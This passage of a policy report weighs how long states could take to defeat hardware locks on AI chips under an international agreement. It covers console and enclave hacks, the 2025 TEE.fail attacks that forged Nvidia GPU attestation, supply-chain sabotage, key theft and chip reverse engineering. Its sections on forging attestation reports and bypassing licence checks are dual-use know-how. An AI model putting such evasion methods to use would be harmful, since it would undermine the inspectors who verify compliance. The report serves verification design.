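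The Xbox One lasted far longer. It had layered defences and a hardened start-up process, and it remained largely unhacked while other consoles of its era were hacked, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen got past the start-up code by disturbing the processor's power supply. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* notes that he had to develop new tools to see what the console was doing. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that Microsoft can't patch the flaw, but that the attack works only on the original 2013 model and is too complex for widespread use.

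The PlayStation 4 went on sale a week before the Xbox One, and fail0verflow had Linux running on it within about two years. Microsoft's better design probably explains much of the difference, but hobbyists also had less reason to attack the Xbox One. From 2016 Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a developer mode, and many of the console's games were also available on PCs. Hobbyists also mostly left the PlayStation 3 alone while Sony officially allowed Linux on it. Sony removed that option in April 2010, and fail0verflow argued that the removal led skilled hobbyists to attack the console.

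A state that wants to train a forbidden model has no such alternative, unless it has enough legacy chips. So the Xbox One shows that a mass-market chip can resist amateurs for 12 years, but it lasted that long partly because they had little interest in breaking it.

### A certified chip and a phone

In 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, an American engineer who specialised in taking chips apart, broke a better-protected target, a security chip in Infineon's SLE 66 family. The chip had passed an independent security certification, and computers used chips like it to store keys. After about six months of work, Tarnovsky got through its protective layers and read the data moving inside it. Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, but that independent testers thought it took too much skill to affect many users.

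For an AI agreement, the six months the attack took matter more than the five years the chip had been on the market. One specialist with a good laboratory did the work, and a state could have several teams trying different ideas at once. Infineon's reply is also reasonable, though. Tarnovsky had learned to extract secrets from a chip by delicate work on its surface, which is very different from modifying 100,000 accelerators and having them all still work afterwards.

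The iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the phone's keys, has one of the better security records. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, considered it an exception to the general pattern of failure because it had largely held up in recent years. In 2020 a Chinese team called Pangu showed a flaw in the permanent code of older versions, and Apple could fix it only in newer phones.

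But by 2018, American police forces could already buy GrayKey, a device that guessed iPhone passcodes despite the Enclave's limits on guessing, reportedly for $15,000 or more. Its makers kept the method secret, so the "first public break" in the table came at least two years after the first useful one.

### Confidential computing

The enclaves in the last four rows of the table matter most for AI agreements. *Confidential computing* means running a program inside a protected part of a processor, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, so that even the machine's operator can't read or change it. The processor also produces attestations, which let a remote customer check that the protection is on. Intel sells this as SGX and TDX, and AMD as SEV-SNP. Nvidia introduced it for GPUs with the H100, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises it for the two later generations, including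 whole racks of the newest.

Many proposals for chip mechanisms build on this technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six independent layers of verification, and the one inside the chip relies on confidential computing and secure boot. The chip would keep traces of what it had done, which inspectors could analyse without seeing the owner's secrets. Rohlf suggests that Nvidia's version could in theory be the platform for a licensing scheme.

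However, its makers designed it to protect cloud customers from hackers and dishonest administrators in buildings that the cloud company guards. Under an AI agreement, the party that might cheat owns the building and employs the guards.

### Three attacks in 2025

In autumn 2025 academic researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three physical attacks on enclaves. Each uses a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, but the server's owner already does.

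The equipment was cheap. Battering RAM used equipment costing less than $50 and WireTap about $1,000, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. Both worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, which current servers use, for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues in *TEE.fail*, who built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reported that the attack took three minutes and that one version of the equipment fitted in a briefcase.

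All three attacks exploit the same weakness. The processor encrypts whatever it sends to memory, but the same data written to the same location always produces the same encrypted result. Someone watching the traffic can recognise repeats and sometimes work out secrets from them without the encryption key.

TEE.fail extracted the attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as trusted. With this key, the researchers could sign a false statement on any computer, even one with another company's processor, and a remote customer would accept it as coming from a genuine Intel enclave. On AMD's latest servers, they extracted secret keys from inside a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on a real one), despite a feature AMD had added to stop earlier attacks of this kind.

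The researchers defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation without extracting a key from a GPU or getting inside one. An attestation report was not tied to the virtual machine that presented it, so they could borrow a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. Combined with the stolen Intel key, this let them run AI programs without protection while passing Nvidia's checks. Goodin lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as affected.

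A state could use TEE.fail against inspectors by having a compliant GPU produce reports on behalf of a GPU in a secret training run. Inspectors could make this harder by keeping a list of every chip's identity and looking for duplicates. Because TEE.fail forges evidence, it helps with covert defeat and could deprive other governments of most of their warning time, but it would not unlock a chip that needs a licence to run.

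The memory attacks also don't transfer directly to accelerators. A server's ordinary memory plugs into slots, which leave room for an extra circuit board. An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory sits inside the same package as the chip, so an attacker would have to open the package first. Nobody has publicly shown such an attack on an H100, but outsiders have had trouble studying Nvidia's system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes it as complex and proprietary, with few detailed specifications. The lack of a published break into the GPU itself is therefore only weak evidence that it is secure.

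### The chipmakers' answers

Intel and AMD both replied that their products were never meant to stop such physical attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that these attacks remained outside the scope of its protection. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigation, for the same reason. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD had given the same answer about an earlier physical attack on its memory protection.

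Nvidia told Goodin that it knew of the research and that physical controls, in addition to features like Intel's, would reduce the risk to GPUs. Goodin also found Nvidia claiming elsewhere that its confidential computing protected against "anyone with physical access to the servers". HD Moore, a veteran security researcher, was surprised that Intel and AMD excluded physical access "when it's the entire point".

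Intel and AMD don't promise that these products will withstand physical attacks, even by a hobbyist with a soldering iron. That exclusion is defensible for a cloud company that guards its hardware well, but it rules out using the products unchanged in an AI agreement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for chip mechanisms that withstand physical attacks by well-resourced actors, potentially including states.

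Intel's early enclaves, in ordinary PCs, used stronger memory encryption that produces a different output each time it encrypts the same data, but they protected only a few hundred megabytes. Servers may need to protect a terabyte or more, and Intel told Goodin that fuller protection would significantly raise the cost of owning them. A small supervising chip like flexHEG's guarantee processor might avoid this trade-off, because it has much less memory to protect and could keep its most important secrets on its own silicon.

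### New attacks and partial fixes in 2026

The problem remained largely unsolved in late 2026. In a technical paper, Intel (2026) says that even the stronger of its two memory protection modes offers only partial secrecy and partial protection against altered data when the attacker has physical access, and no protection if that attacker replaces current data with an older copy. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

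Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe a separate attack that recovered the root secret of AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors using only software, without physical access. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret, so anyone who has it can forge a report that the chip is running any firmware version, however new. AMD had briefly acknowledged one of the underlying flaws in a 2021 bulletin that gave no technical details, but nobody had publicly exploited it. The flaw is in start-up code that AMD can't change.

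Shen and Qin reported the two parts of their attack in January and April 2026. AMD published advice on the first part in May, but said the second required no action because it depended on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. Each chip has its own root secret, so an attacker has to repeat the process on every chip, but software can automate this, and Shen and Qin have published theirs. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that a server's operator can still observe some of what happens inside Intel TDX through hardware that the enclave shares with the rest of the machine.

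AMD has released fixes for some attacks that it regards as out of scope. In December 2025 it released new firmware for several server processors after academics found a physical attack on their security processor, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. AMD seems to have fixed this problem because firmware could solve it, whereas better memory encryption would require new chips.

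Most of the new defences currently try to establish who manages the machine. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes and proposes that organisations sign certificates for the processors they manage. A customer could then check that a processor belongs to, for example, a reputable cloud company. The check takes a few milliseconds and works with enclaves from Intel, AMD and Arm. Intel and AMD also have their own narrower schemes.

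This works well for someone who rents a server and worries that it is actually somewhere a criminal can physically reach it, but it doesn't help an inspector who distrusts the organisation that signs the certificate. Sakurai's design explicitly assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines, but in an AI agreement the organisation is the possible attacker. The approach could help only if inspectors or a neutral body controlled access to the building.

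### Why some devices lasted longer

The worst failures in the table came from secrets that many devices shared, such as the key that opened every original Xbox and the signing key for the PlayStation 3. Rohlf argues that the cost of defeating an AI chip mechanism should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips, which requires each chip to have its own secret.

Separate secrets alone are not enough. Intel's processors have their own attestation keys, but an attacker could use one stolen key to forge reports for any number of machines if the customer accepted every valid key. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of approved processors. If inspectors kept such a list and expected a report from each processor on it, the state would have to steal a key from every server whose reports it wanted to forge.

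Stealing the keys from a whole fleet might still not take long. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators, with eight to a server, fills 12,500 servers. If each server had one key and each theft took an hour, including the time to shut down and restart the server, 50 teams would need 250 hours, or about ten days. Hiding 12,500 interruptions from inspectors would be harder.

Devices also lasted longer when their makers could repair them. Microsoft patched the Xbox 360's software flaw within weeks, and Intel recovered from the 2018 attack on SGX with updates and new keys. By contrast, the Switch, the original Xbox One and AMD's first SEV-SNP processors had flaws connected with start-up code that nobody can rewrite. Putting a licence check in permanent code protects it against tampering but also prevents its designer from correcting mistakes.

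Updates work only if the owner installs them. Console makers can press owners to install them, because an owner who refuses loses online play and new games. An authority that issues licences has similar leverage while an agreement lasts, since it could refuse to license a chip with old firmware. That leverage ends when the state leaves the agreement, and an attack the state has kept secret until then will work on the firmware installed that day.

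Attackers can exploit the code that accepts updates. In February 2025 Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors checked signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, according to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk. Attackers could load their own microcode and undermine SEV-SNP. A firmware licence would have to avoid this kind of class break, which occurred here in a product from a large company with an experienced security team.

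### The public record as evidence about states

States may do much better than the attackers in the table. The record leaves out secret breaks, and GrayKey shows that even a small company can use a secret method for years. Rohlf also expects an adversary to invest far more in defeating a chip mechanism than anyone invests in unlocking iPhones.

A state's advantage over public attackers is mostly people and persistence rather than money, because the public attacks were already cheap. Even if the $170,000 estimate had been correct, 50 sets of equipment would have cost $8.5 million, a tiny amount next to $3 billion of chips. A state can employ 20 people like Tarnovsky full-time, give them unlimited chips to ruin, and steal the design documents that outsiders have to reconstruct.

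The record is also biased in the other direction, because researchers rarely publish failed attacks. The certified enclosures in the earlier section on tamper resistance have no public breaks, so they have no break date to list in a table like this one. Including every device that attackers tried and abandoned would make secure hardware look stronger, though nobody knows by how much.

Public attackers have mostly attempted something easier than a state would have to. A researcher can show that a chip is insecure by extracting one secret from one machine once, but a state would need to defeat the governance mechanisms on tens of thousands of chips and keep those chips working for months.

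The Xbox 360's hardware attack required a small added chip in each console, which repeated the attack at every startup and sometimes needed several tries. A player could wait through the failed tries, but in a large training run one failed chip can stop all the others. Meta's run on 16,000 H100s stopped about nine times a day for ordinary reasons, and the same rate per chip would mean about 54 stoppages a day on 100,000 chips. If a crude bypass made each chip fail one extra time per year, it would add another 274 stoppages a day, and the run would stop every four or five minutes.

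Engineers could reduce the damage by splitting the run into groups that tolerate failures, or by keeping spare chips. They could also look for a bypass that doesn't make chips less reliable, such as a stolen signing key. But none of the attackers in the table had to solve this problem at anything like that scale.

The record is therefore most useful for estimating how long a state would need to find a flaw and make an attack work, the stages it can complete in advance. Small teams have usually done both within a few years of a device going on sale, which is discouraging because an agreement might last longer than that. The record contains much less evidence about how long a state would need to apply a physical attack to a whole fleet.

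## What states have done to hardware and supply chains

States can interfere with a device while it is being designed, built or shipped, whereas hobbyists and academics usually attack it after it has been sold. Leaked documents and journalists have exposed several such state operations, but none was a mass unlocking of restricted chips. In most of them, a state secretly weakened other people's equipment to spy on them. These operations are better evidence of how long a state can prepare in secret than of how long it would need to unlock its own chips.

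### Interception during shipping

*Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of Hardest Targets*, a June 2010 article by an NSA manager in an internal newsletter, describes how agency staff diverted servers and routers bound for foreign customers to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repacked the boxes and sent them on. One implant, in equipment for Syria's state telecommunications company, first contacted the NSA after several months. It turned out to give the agency access to a mobile phone network as well as the internet backbone.

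The public learned of this almost four years later. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) reported that the journalist Glenn Greenwald had published the newsletter in a book, with a photograph of an NSA team working on a Cisco router. Cisco noted in its *Customer Recommendations* that the document named no specific products and disclosed no new vulnerabilities, so it had no particular flaw to fix. Cisco later offered to ship equipment to fake addresses, according to Schneier's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015).

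The NSA also kept a stock of ready-made tools. In December 2013 Der Spiegel published 49 pages of an agency catalogue from 2008 and 2009, which offered implants for products from Cisco, Dell, Apple and others. Prices ranged from nothing to $250,000, according to Security Affairs. Agents could install many of the tools over the internet, but had to intercept the device to install others. Der Spiegel's *Shopping for Spy Gear* found no sign that the manufacturers had helped or even known. A state could likewise have working attacks on chip mechanisms ready before it has chosen a target.

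A state in an AI agreement has less need to intercept its own chips, since they will reach its data centres anyway. It might gain more by intercepting the inspectors' equipment, such as sensors or separately shipped guarantee processors. Its rivals could also use interception. Petrie and Aarne worry that a state might hide sabotage in another country's governed chips, making the chips fail on a signal or produce unpredictable errors. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

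The best-known accusation against China is disputed. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server motherboards sold by Supermicro, an American company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a follow-up in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Such an attack is technically possible, but the story is too uncertain to use as evidence of what China has done.

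### Flaws planted before sale

The longest known operation involved Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it in 1970 for about $7 million. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) reports that the two agencies rigged the company's machines so they could read the messages, and that more than 120 countries bought its equipment. The BND left in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

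Planting a flaw in a commercial cipher machine took years. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the NSA found a way to make an electronic cipher that looked random to others but that the agency could break. In March 1965 it delivered the design for Crypto AG's first electronic machine, the H-460. The company's engineers had almost no experience with electronics, and the machine was not ready until 1970. The Italian army ordered 280, found serious faults in the first 82, and sent them all back. A corrected version came out in 1972, seven years after the NSA delivered the design.

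After that slow start, the weakness came with every machine, so the agencies didn't have to tamper with each customer's equipment. The operation also survived Iran's arrest of a company salesman for espionage in 1992 and a 1995 Baltimore Sun report on the company's links to American intelligence. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Swiss intelligence had known of the CIA's role since 1993, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*. The full story came out only in February 2020, in *'The intelligence coup of the century'* (Miller, 2020) and in reports by German and Swiss broadcasters.

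A state that helped design a chip mechanism could try something similar. Petrie's off-switch, for example, relies on each security block generating unpredictable numbers. If a state had planted a generator whose output it could predict, it could request licences for future numbers while the agreement was still in force, then use those licences after leaving. The regulator might notice it was signing too many licences, but if it didn't, the state's defeat time on the day of the breach would be close to zero.

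A planted flaw can be hard to keep in place. Most of Crypto AG's staff knew nothing about the operation, and NSA visitors in August 1970 worried that the engineers would improve the machines for almost any customer who asked. A chip designer who doesn't know about a planted flaw might similarly remove it while fixing something else.

Israel's attack on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, shows that a state can also make hidden physical changes to thousands of devices. On 17 September 2024, thousands of the group's pagers exploded, followed by many of its walkie-talkies the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about 3,000. Two months later, Israel's prime minister acknowledged that he had approved the operation. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had received about 5,000 pagers and that the explosive was inside the batteries. Hezbollah had put the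 pagers through airport scanners in February and found nothing, according to the same report. Former Israeli agents told the American programme *60 Minutes* that the walkie-talkie operation had begun about ten years earlier and the pager operation in 2022.

The pagers took about two years to prepare and then went undetected for about seven months, although their users had reason to be suspicious. But a battery is much simpler than an accelerator, and Israel needed the pagers to explode only once, whereas a state that modified its own chips would need them to keep working for months. The attack may matter more for whether states accept chip mechanisms at all, because few governments will now be comfortable filling their data centres with sealed hardware from a rival.

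### Stolen keys

In February 2015 The Intercept reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had hacked Gemalto, a Dutch maker of SIM cards. The company supplied about 450 network operators, according to the NYU Privacy Research Group's *Gemalto hacking shows that NSA and GCHQ are not shy about targeting* (2015). Each SIM card contains a secret key, and the phone network has a copy. Anyone who steals the copy can listen to calls on older networks without touching the phone.

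The scale of the theft is disputed. Schneier described it as covering billions of phones in *NSA/GCHQ Hacks SIM Card Database and Steals Billions of Keys*. Gemalto (2015) investigated for six days and agreed that an operation had "probably happened". It had detected two sophisticated intrusions in June and July 2010, but said they had reached only its office networks, where it did not store SIM keys. The leaked documents recorded the theft of 300,000 keys from a Somali operator, which Gemalto said had never been its customer. Security researchers thought Gemalto was playing down the breach, according to Android Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys*.

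According to Gemalto, the agencies tried to intercept keys on their way from the card makers to the phone companies because attacking large numbers of SIM cards one by one is extremely difficult. This failed against Pakistani networks, which received their keys through a more secure system. A state with 100,000 locked accelerators would have the same reason to look for a key before building 200 workstations.

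Spies have stolen signing keys too. Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet malware in 2010 and widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its makers signed parts of it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese technology companies, so Windows accepted the malware as legitimate software.

A licensing authority could protect its key better than those companies did. A SIM key has to be sent to the phone company, but a signing key can stay inside one guarded security module permanently. However, a thief doesn't need to remove the key if an insider can get the module to sign whatever the thief wants. An authority that signs billions of licences a day would also find it hard to keep the module offline.

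Gemalto noticed the intrusions in 2010 but couldn't tell who was behind them until the leak almost five years later. A state could likewise steal a licensing key years before it broke an agreement. The stolen SIM keys soon lost their value because most SIM cards in the targeted countries were prepaid and lasted only three to six months, but accelerators last for years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends revoking stolen keys, as cryptographic systems commonly allow. But the regulator has to discover the theft first, and chips with a public key in their permanent wiring might not be able to switch to a new one.

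### Taking chips apart

A state that can't plant a flaw or steal a key has to study the chip. American intelligence was doing this with Apple's processors by 2011, according to The Intercept's *The CIA Campaign to Steal Apple's Secrets* (2015). At a secret annual conference sponsored by the CIA, researchers presented two ways to extract a key that Apple used to encrypt its firmware. One was to measure the processor's power use and electromagnetic emissions, and the other was to take the key physically from the chip. Apple had introduced the processor, the A4, only the year before. The leaked documents don't show whether either method worked.

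Commercial laboratories also take advanced chips apart, mostly to investigate faults, support patent lawsuits or learn about competitors. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, technicians usually remove the chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope, and engineers then reconstruct the circuits from the images.

Simple questions about a chip, such as who made it, take days to answer, but working out what its circuits do takes far longer. When Huawei unexpectedly released a phone with an advanced Chinese processor in August 2023, the Canadian company TechInsights needed less than a week to identify the manufacturer, SMIC, and its 7-nanometre process.

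A rough calculation gives an idea of the imaging time. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres. Suppose that each pixel covers 5 nanometres by 5 nanometres and that a microscope records 50 million pixels per second, both of which are assumptions. One layer then takes

$$\frac{814 \times 10^{12}\ \text{nm}^2}{25\ \text{nm}^2 \times 5 \times 10^{7}\ \text{s}^{-1}} \approx 650{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 7.5\ \text{days}.$$

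One microscope would take about five months to image 20 layers. But a state with 20 microscopes and 20 copies of the chip could strip each copy down to a different layer and finish imaging in about a week. If it knew which square millimetre held the licence check, one microscope could image all 20 layers of that area in under five hours. Preparing the samples and interpreting the images would probably take longer than the imaging.

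Less is public about China's capacity. A Beijing company, Cellixsoft, sells circuit analysis, and SMIC must be able to examine its own faulty 7-nanometre chips, so China has at least some of the necessary equipment and skills. Its government laboratories may be much better, but they don't publish their results.

A complete map of a chip would show engineers where to edit it, or reveal a mistake they could exploit without editing anything, but it would not include the signing key.

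### Hundreds of people, or thousands

How quickly a state finds a flaw depends partly on how many people are looking for it. Petrie and Aarne's threat model for flexHEG distinguishes three cases. A company cheating its regulator would probably use only a few trusted employees, because any of them might become a whistleblower. (Dozens took part in Volkswagen's deception over diesel emissions.) A state cheating in secret could perhaps use hundreds of specialists, and a state that had openly broken its commitments might use thousands.

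These figures are judgements, but they seem reasonable. The 840 technicians in the worked example would be too many for most secret projects, but an open project could easily afford them. They would all be doing the same job, so a state could speed up the work by hiring more people and buying more workstations.

Twenty teams that try different ideas will probably find a flaw sooner than one team, but they won't be 20 times faster, because each still needs time to learn how the chip works. AI tools that search for flaws may soon matter more than the number of people.

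### An order to the chip's maker

Engineers at the company that made the chip can skip the search. If a manufacturer can sign firmware that adds a licence requirement, it can normally sign firmware that removes it. A government with power over the manufacturer could order it to do so.

In the closest public precedent, a US judge ordered Apple in February 2016 to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have had to write and sign a version of its software without some of the usual protections. It told the court that this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and it refused. The government dropped the case about six weeks after the order, when an outside party found another way into the phone.

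Apple had a reason to make the job sound difficult, so four weeks may be an overestimate. New firmware for an accelerator could be easier or harder to write, but it would be a small project compared with an attack on the silicon, and the chipmaker's engineers would already have the design documents and test equipment. The legal fight might take longer than the engineering, though a government abandoning an AI treaty would probably have emergency powers ready. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work.

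Suppose two states each have the fleet from the worked example, with the same lock on the same chips, and neither has prepared. The first hosts the chips' maker, which needs four weeks to write and sign new firmware and three days to install it. That state finishes the forbidden model on about day 116. The second needs a year to find a flaw and four hours to unlock each chip, and it finishes on day 494, more than a year after the first. If both had prepared in secret, the first would finish on day 88 and the second on day 129.

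The United States would have this advantage with Nvidia's chips, and China would have it with Huawei's. An agreement that put Nvidia's locks on data centres in both countries would therefore restrain China much more than the United States. China would be unlikely to accept such an agreement unless it took away Nvidia's power to remove the locks. States with no AI chipmaker of their own, such as India or Saudi Arabia, would be at a disadvantage with either company's chips.

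A state can sometimes get cooperation from a manufacturer based in another country. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA agreed in 1960 to pay the Swiss-based owner of Crypto AG $600,000, plus $75,000 a year, to keep secure machines away from certain countries. The CIA bought the company ten years later. A chip manufacturer could also help by producing a batch of unmarked chips without the mechanism, although that would take much longer than signing a file.

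### Splitting the keys

The most direct defense is to ensure that no single company or government can sign new firmware alone. In a *threshold signature* scheme, $n$ parties each hold a share of the key, and any $k$ of them can together produce a valid signature. A thief would have to steal $k$ shares, and a government that ordered its own chipmaker to sign would still need $k-1$ more.

A higher threshold also makes it easier to block a signature, since this takes only $n-k+1$ refusals. If three out of five states had to approve, any three could block. If all five had to approve, a thief would need all five shares, but any one state could stop everyone's licences, which would be a frightening amount of power in a crisis. The parties could use different thresholds for different decisions, and Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring different stakeholders to approve different kinds of update. A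 routine licence might need two signatures, and a change to the rules might need all five.

Splitting one key is not enough if someone could use another key to bypass the protection. Different companies make some of an accelerator's components, and those components may have their own firmware. Even if the guarantee processor accepted only jointly signed updates, the maker might be able to route data around it by changing the accelerator's own firmware alone. The parties would have to find every key that could be used to weaken the mechanism and either split or destroy it.

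### Open designs and sampled chips

A split key doesn't protect against a flaw planted in the design. The usual answer is an open design, as in flexHEG. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that openness would also help cheaters find flaws, especially if there were too little time to fix them, and suggests publishing only some details. Chipmakers may also lose fewer trade secrets through openness than they fear, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs.

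Inspectors checking sampled chips against the published design would have to trace the circuit connections as well as compare images. According to the same working paper, a chip might contain the approved security circuit as a decoy, with nothing important connected to it. Inspectors would also have to read the chip's first start-up code directly from its memory, because malicious start-up code could give a false report about itself.

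As with inspections for tampering, a small sample is enough to catch a state that alters a large share of its chips. If half the chips had a secret alteration, a random sample of five would include at least one altered chip 97% of the time.

Recognising the alteration is harder. Puschner and colleagues tested this on four real chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). One team made 40 small changes to the design files, and the other compared those files with microscope images of the finished chips. The second team found 37 of the changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features of the four. Leading accelerators have much smaller features, although a separate guarantee processor could use an older process that is easier to inspect.

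Comparing chip images with plans also can't reveal a flaw in the plans themselves. If a state had slipped a weak random number generator into the published design, every chip would still match the design. Someone would have to notice the weakness by reading the design, and the state's experts would presumably have tried to make it look like an ordinary engineering choice.

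## Chips already installed without governance features

A legacy chip has no lock, so its defeat time is zero, and a state that openly breaks an agreement can start training on it the same day. In the earlier example, 50,000 legacy chips meant the breakout would take at most 174 days, however strong the locks on the other chips were. That limit applies until inspectors remove the legacy chips, engineers add locks to them, or they wear out.

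If governments signed an agreement today, every accelerator in the world would start out as a legacy chip.

### The stock and its owners

AI chips vary greatly in speed, so the research group Epoch AI measures the world's stock in *H100-equivalents*. It divides the 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for an H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

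The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google held around 5 million of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. (The 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten cite are probably H100-equivalents too.) The stock has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026.

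Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reports that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China has about 18% of the world's accelerators by number, a higher share than its computing power because many of its chips are weaker models. Inspectors would have to deal with individual chips, so China's stock would take more work to bring under control than its computing power suggests.

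Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The parties to an agreement would have little trouble finding those chips.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are harder to find because the maker's sales records lead to the wrong company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

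Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of all smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers by their likely sales. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Their closeness is encouraging, but both depend on guesses about what journalists and prosecutors have missed.

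Other evidence suggests a similar scale. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, which may be Epoch AI's count of physical chips (466,000). *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest smuggling indictment, $3 billion, roughly the difference, would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents.

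Chipmakers can't always account for their chips either. In one case Epoch AI lists, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's checks found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Nobody has shown publicly where the other roughly 50,000 went, or that they reached China.

These figures suggest that China had roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The 300,000 in the allegations would equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, so those two sources supplied about 1.2 million. The median estimate for smuggling adds the rest. A tenth of these chips could finish the forbidden run from the earlier example in about 46 days, so that example's assumption of 50,000 legacy chips was modest.

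China's stock may soon grow quickly through legal sales. An American rule from January 2026 could allow exports of up to one million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. Those chips would add almost a third to the 1.9 million.

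Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out. Rented chips would be less useful in an open breach, because the host country could cut off access.

### Schedules for replacing the stock

Petrie and Aarne estimate how long flexHEG would take to displace ordinary accelerators if engineers built it into new chips. They allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier, a range they take from Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work.

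The 2024 CNAS report gives a similar total of five and a half to eight years, which combines its estimate for development with about four years for the new chips to spread.

The stock of AI compute has since grown faster than the 2.3-fold a year that forecasters commonly assumed, so new chips will outnumber old ones sooner. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the latest annual growth figure is 2.6-fold.

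But the manufacturers don't seem to have started developing flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, so that it could be built into the huge data centres planned for 2025 to 2030. On their schedule, a manufacturer that began in January 2027 would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. The mechanisms that have advanced most, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, report on chips but can't stop them.

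Each year of delay makes the problem larger, because companies keep installing chips without locks. If the installed stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 would become about 130 million a year later and 340 million the year after that. This is a good argument for putting a simple firmware licence on new chips early, even if better hardware is on the way.

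### Dilution

If every new accelerator has a governance mechanism from a certain date, and the world's total computing power grows by a factor of $g$ each year, legacy chips provide $1/g^n$ of the total after $n$ years. The table does not account for chips that fail.

| Yearly growth in total computing | Legacy share after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 38% | 15% | 6% | 2% |
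| 2.3-fold | 43% | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% | 20% |
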